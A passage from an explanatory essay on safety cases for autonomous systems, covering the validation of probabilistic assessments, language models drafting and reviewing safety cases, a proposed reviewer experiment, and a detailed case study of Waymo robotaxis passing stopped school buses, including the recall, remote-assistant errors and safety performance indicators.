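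Nair and colleagues instead presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. These answers are only opinions about accuracy, and people who have just watched a presentation may want to please the presenter.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid one of the problems by checking the logic first and calculating probabilities only for a case that is already sound. The robot's team would therefore have to deal with the unsupported hazard before calculating anything. Calculations could still help find the claims that most affect the result. They are much less suitable for deciding whether a case passes, because a team under pressure could keep adjusting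 the weights until it did.

### Safety cases that language models write or review

Safety cases can be too long for anyone to review thoroughly. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that a case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They warn that reviewers of such a case may focus on its presentation instead of its reasoning. Language models could help by reading every page.

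Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used the rules to write instructions for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models then reviewed several cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models reviewed the cases reasonably well, but they sometimes reported problems that didn't exist or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still have to check and refine the reviews.

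All four models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may well do better. The larger limitation is that the experiment scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review could score well on all three while missing the most important fault. To decide how far to trust a model, a regulator needs to know how many real faults it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

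Suppose a safety case has 200 steps, ten of them faulty. A model flags eight of the faulty steps and 10% of the sound ones, so 19 of its 27 flags are false alarms. If engineers read every step and also use the flags, they gain a second check. If they read only the 27 flagged steps, they save a lot of time but miss the other two faults.

Other researchers want to automate the writing of safety cases. Chen and colleagues propose spreadsheet templates from which software can draw the final diagrams. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "builder" that updates the case automatically after each round of design or testing, and a "validator" that regulators or accredited third parties use to check it. Automatic updates would help because many safety cases are out of date soon after sign-off.

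The new risk is that language models make it easy to produce a fluent argument without supporting analysis. The gaps in the Nimrod case were visible, since anyone who read the hazard log could have seen the words "open" and "unclassified". A language model asked to complete the log could have written a plausible paragraph on why H73 was tolerable, and only an expert would have noticed that no analysis supported it. A similar model reviewing the case might well have accepted the explanation.

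Developers can reduce this risk by letting a model draft a claim only when it can link the claim to a specific test or analysis, and leaving a visible gap otherwise. Someone still has to read the linked document, because a real test report can cover the wrong distance or an old version of the software. Using language models to suggest defeaters may be safer, because a poor suggestion wastes a few minutes but doesn't hide a hazard the way a poor justification can.

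### A study that could settle it

Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether evidence could decide between rules that set goals and rules that prescribe methods. They reached no definite answer but suggested how researchers might find such evidence. For safety cases, an experiment could test the central disagreement fairly directly.

Researchers would prepare evidence files for several versions of a system such as the office robot. Some versions would be safe, and others would contain a serious fault that a careful reader could discover from the file. Experienced reviewers would then decide which versions to approve. Half of them, chosen at random, would receive only the evidence, and the others would receive the same evidence with a written safety argument. The results might follow one of two patterns, shown here with invented figures:

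| What reviewers receive | Safe versions approved | Unsafe versions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 80% | 40% |
| Evidence and argument, if arguments expose faults | 85% | 20% |
| Evidence and argument, if arguments mainly persuade | 95% | 60% |

The safe versions are necessary because reviewers who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If each reviewer judged one unsafe version, the study would need about 80 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%. That is far more than the 21 experts in the survey by Nair and colleagues, but a small expense for an industry that has to write these documents anyway. A third group could receive arguments that list their defeaters, and a fourth could receive arguments drafted by a language model.

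This experiment would test only the effect on readers. To test the effect on authors, researchers would give design teams the same faulty robot and the same number of hours. Half the teams would write a safety case as they worked, and the other half would spend the time saved on writing on extra hazard analysis and testing. The researchers would then count the serious faults each team had fixed.

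The two experiments could easily have different results. If writing an argument helped designers find faults but reading it made reviewers too trusting, companies should keep writing safety cases, and regulators should read the evidence and the list of unresolved doubts before the argument.

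## How the three aspects interact: robotaxis and stopped school buses

Even a convincing safety case describes the system as it was when reviewers read it, so it can become outdated as the software changes, the fleet grows and people discover new hazards. Waymo's problem with stopped school buses is a well-documented example because American regulators have published much of their correspondence with the company. The problem began with two conflicting rules in the software, and later also involved the evidence for a repair and the people who were meant to help the cars in uncertain situations.

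All 50 states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus), according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

### From the first video to the recall

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no violations of this kind until a software release of 20 August 2025, which most cars received in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on to clear the path.

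On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said in October that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, and had kept a safe distance from the children. That explanation concerned what the car could detect, but the recall report two months later attributed the failure to a decision.

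NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been other incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon reported 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In one, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that such events were becoming more frequent, and traced them to the feature for priority vehicles. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a correction before the next scheduled update. All affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. In the new software, staying stopped for a school bus takes precedence over making way for another vehicle.

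The district wrote that five violations had occurred since 5 November, when Waymo told it by letter that updates were in place, School Bus Fleet reports. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, because the rollout had only begun that day. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). In Topka's email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to pause, a district spokesperson told CBS News.

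On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car passed another Austin bus. The bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* (2025). Waymo decided on a recall the next day and filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall required no further work on the cars because they already had the software that Waymo named as the remedy.

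### The question to the remote assistant

The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of them. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road in Austin. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

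1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus on its own side of the road.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

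There was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The NTSB does not mention any attempt to make way for the bus. The car waited, sent a request for help and acted on the reply. The November software may therefore have corrected the fault it was written to fix without removing the hazard of a car passing a school bus while children get on or off.

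### What the later incidents say about the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason: "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The query was still open on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

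The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty software was widely deployed for only about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 40 in the next 36 school weeks, while the fleet's weekly mileage doubled. Two thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, although the rate per mile had fallen by three quarters. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

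The Austin figures are also inconclusive. The district counted 19 incidents up to 20 November and four in the following nine weeks. To allow for holidays, we assume 13 school weeks in the first period and six in the second. If the incident rate had stayed the same, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that four or fewer of the 23 incidents fell in the second period.

At most 12 of the 32 incidents that the two districts had reported by late January can have happened after the rollout ended. NHTSA's majority must therefore consist largely of incidents that happened in later months, happened in other places or were not reported by the districts.

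Other figures suggest that the violations had more than one cause from the start. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, but Austin alone had issued 20. Atlanta's count begins in May 2025, before the August release that Waymo blamed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

### How one weakness led to the next

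The law told Waymo what the cars had to do, but it did not settle how they should do it. Engineers still had to specify how a car recognises active signals, what it assumes when it can't see them, and which rule wins when two conflict. The cars had a rule to stay put and a rule to keep out of the way, and the second could override the first. A rulebook of the kind described earlier would have made the ranking explicit. The Atlanta car needed an additional rule for signals that are out of view, such as:

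*While a school bus is stopped and the car has not confirmed that its signals are off, the car shall not pass the bus.*

Under this requirement, the car stays where it is when uncertain. It could then wait a long time behind an empty parked bus, so it must also be allowed to turn round and take another route.

The gap in the specification then weakened the evidence. The keep-clear feature was old, and years of driving without such violations had seemed to support it. That experience became much weaker evidence when the August release changed the predictions the feature relied on. Testing the new predictions alone might have shown an improvement, because they caused harm only when combined with the old rule beside a school bus.

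The evidence for the repair had a similar limit. Waymo reported "successful validation" but did not describe the tests or the pass mark, and the first cars received the software six days after the committee's decision. A test showing that a car no longer moves off to make way for a bus doesn't show that cars have stopped passing school buses for other reasons, which need their own tests.

The last protection was a remote agent, who got wrong the same question the car could not answer. The NTSB has not said why. The agent may have had a poor view or simply made a mistake. Remote help is less reliable than an agent's average error rate suggests, because the car passes on only the difficult cases. Suppose a car is unsure about one bus in 100, and the agent misjudges one in 20 of those buses. Together they make one error in 2,000 buses. If we instead used the agent's error rate on buses chosen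 at random, say one in 1,000, we would expect one error in 100,000 buses and underestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

Waymo could also have narrowed the operating domain until it understood the problem, as it did for other hazards. It added weather restrictions as a temporary remedy after cars drove into standing water in 2026 (NHTSA, 2026), and it suspended motorway driving after cars entered construction zones. Waymo had a reasonable argument against a pause in Austin, since some passengers would have ridden with human drivers, who crash more often. But the district's request covered more than eight hours a day, and a smaller restriction might have been enough. For example, the cars could have avoided streets with scheduled bus stops at those times.

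### Waymo's account

Waymo reports that the behaviour covered by its recall caused no collisions, and that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. It told Fox Business that its records showed the cars proceeding cautiously when no one was present. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", and in January that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. The company also points to its much lower rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo said in November 2026 it had received no citations since March.

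The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Even if none of the 32 passes in Austin and Atlanta led to a collision, the chance of a collision could be as high as 9% per pass, at 95% confidence. The claim about human drivers may well be true, given that five of them passed the bus on 12 January. But it compares the cars with average drivers, many of whom break this law, and a careful driver would have waited. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the rate.

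"Thousands" of encounters is too vague for a comparison, and it may include buses whose signals were off. The period without citations since March includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. The first event that Waymo later linked to the defect led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the missing information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, what criteria remote staff use to let a car proceed, and which measurements and tests Waymo relied on. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the deadline as 20 January 2026. Without those answers, the public can't work out the violation rate before or after the fix, or how many of the later violations involved a remote assistant.

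### The same loop in the office robot

Data from service can reveal a new hazard. The hazard leads to a new requirement, the requirement changes the design, and the design change makes some earlier evidence out of date. The office robot's doorway rule, which limits the robot to 0.3 m/s within 2 m of a doorway, might go through this loop as follows.

The robot's logs from the first month show people squeezing past it as they leave a meeting room, because it takes so long to pass the doorway. The team adds the hazard of someone getting caught between the robot and the door frame. It then adds a requirement that the robot move on after blocking a doorway for five seconds.

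This creates the same kind of conflict as Waymo's. If a person with a trolley is standing half out of the door, one rule tells the robot to move and another tells it to keep 0.3 m away from people. The team has to rank the second rule higher, and then look again at its evidence:

| Evidence | Status after the change |
|---|---|
| Braking tests | Still valid, because the brakes and the speeds are the same |
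| Speed logs near doorways | Still valid for the speed limit, but they contain no cases of the robot moving off to make way |
| Tests near the fire door | The team has to repeat them, because the new rule affects where the robot waits |
| 30,000 hours without a harmful contact | Weaker, because the robot never moved off like this during those hours |

The team could instead keep the robot out of that corridor when meetings end. Nearly all the evidence would still apply, because the robot would be doing nothing new. A restriction is therefore often the quickest safe response to a new hazard, even if the team later replaces it with a better design.

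### Indicators tied to claims

The loop can start only if somebody notices the problem. The safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires are meant to make this systematic. The team pairs each claim with a measurement and decides in advance what value calls for action. For the school buses, the indicators might be:

| Claim | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The car stays put while a bus has its signals on | Illegal passes per 1,000 buses with active signals |
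| No other rule makes the car move off | How often the keep-clear feature activates near a stopped school bus |
| Remote staff judge the signals correctly | Share of answers that a second person, reviewing the video later, finds wrong |
| The car recognises active signals | Share of stop-arm camera recordings in which the car's own log shows no active signals |

The second indicator would probably have risen in mid-September 2025, when most cars received the new predictions. It can rise without a violation, because the feature could also activate near a bus whose signals had just turned off.

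A lower alarm level detects a problem sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 buses with active signals a week, and the safety case allows for one illegal pass a week. If the true rate is one a week and the alarm goes off at four, chance alone will trigger it about once a year. If the true rate rises to four a week, the alarm will take a little under two weeks on average to go off. An alarm set at three passes would react somewhat faster but produce about four false alarms a year. Some single events should also trigger action, such as a car passing a bus while a child is in the road.

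An indicator that relies on the car's own perception can miss failures, because a car that does not recognise the signals won't record that it had to stop. The last row therefore uses the school district's cameras on the buses. A company also has a reason to prefer indicators that make it look good, and a count of citations can improve merely because the police issue fewer of them. Indicators also cover only the claims that someone thought to make.

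### Keeping the safety case current

Indicators show when a claim has failed in service. A continuously updated safety case should also show, before new software reaches the road, which claims the change has put in doubt. Each piece of evidence records the software version, place and conditions it applies to. When developers change a component, a program finds every claim that depends on it and marks those claims as unsupported until somebody renews the evidence. Lee and colleagues' "builder" and Chen and colleagues' templates would automate parts of this work.

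For the August release, such a program could have flagged the claim that the keep-clear feature doesn't interfere with stopping for school buses, but only if someone had written that claim down and linked it to the prediction software. If nobody had thought about the interaction, the program would have reported that everything was in order. Teams could try to avoid this by linking everything to everything, but then each release would cast doubt on hundreds of claims, and engineers would soon start approving them without checking them properly. Even with automatic updates, people would still have to decide whether a restriction is worth its drawbacks for passengers.

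The legal process moves more slowly than the software. Waymo filed its recall 23 days after it had finished installing the remedy, and NHTSA opened its query into the remedy almost a year after that. Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* reports that Waymo would welcome further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time. Companies and regulators could improve the process by agreeing beforehand on indicators, alarm levels and a restriction that takes effect when an indicator reaches its alarm level.

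They would also have to agree on when to lift the restriction. Waymo began resuming motorway driving on 25 June 2026, nine days after it started installing new software for construction zones (Waymo, 2026). Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that on 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway. The state regulator found that earlier corrections had not stopped such incidents and barred the cars from the state's motorways. Waymo then suspended motorway trips everywhere. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes, this time before it had a remedy.
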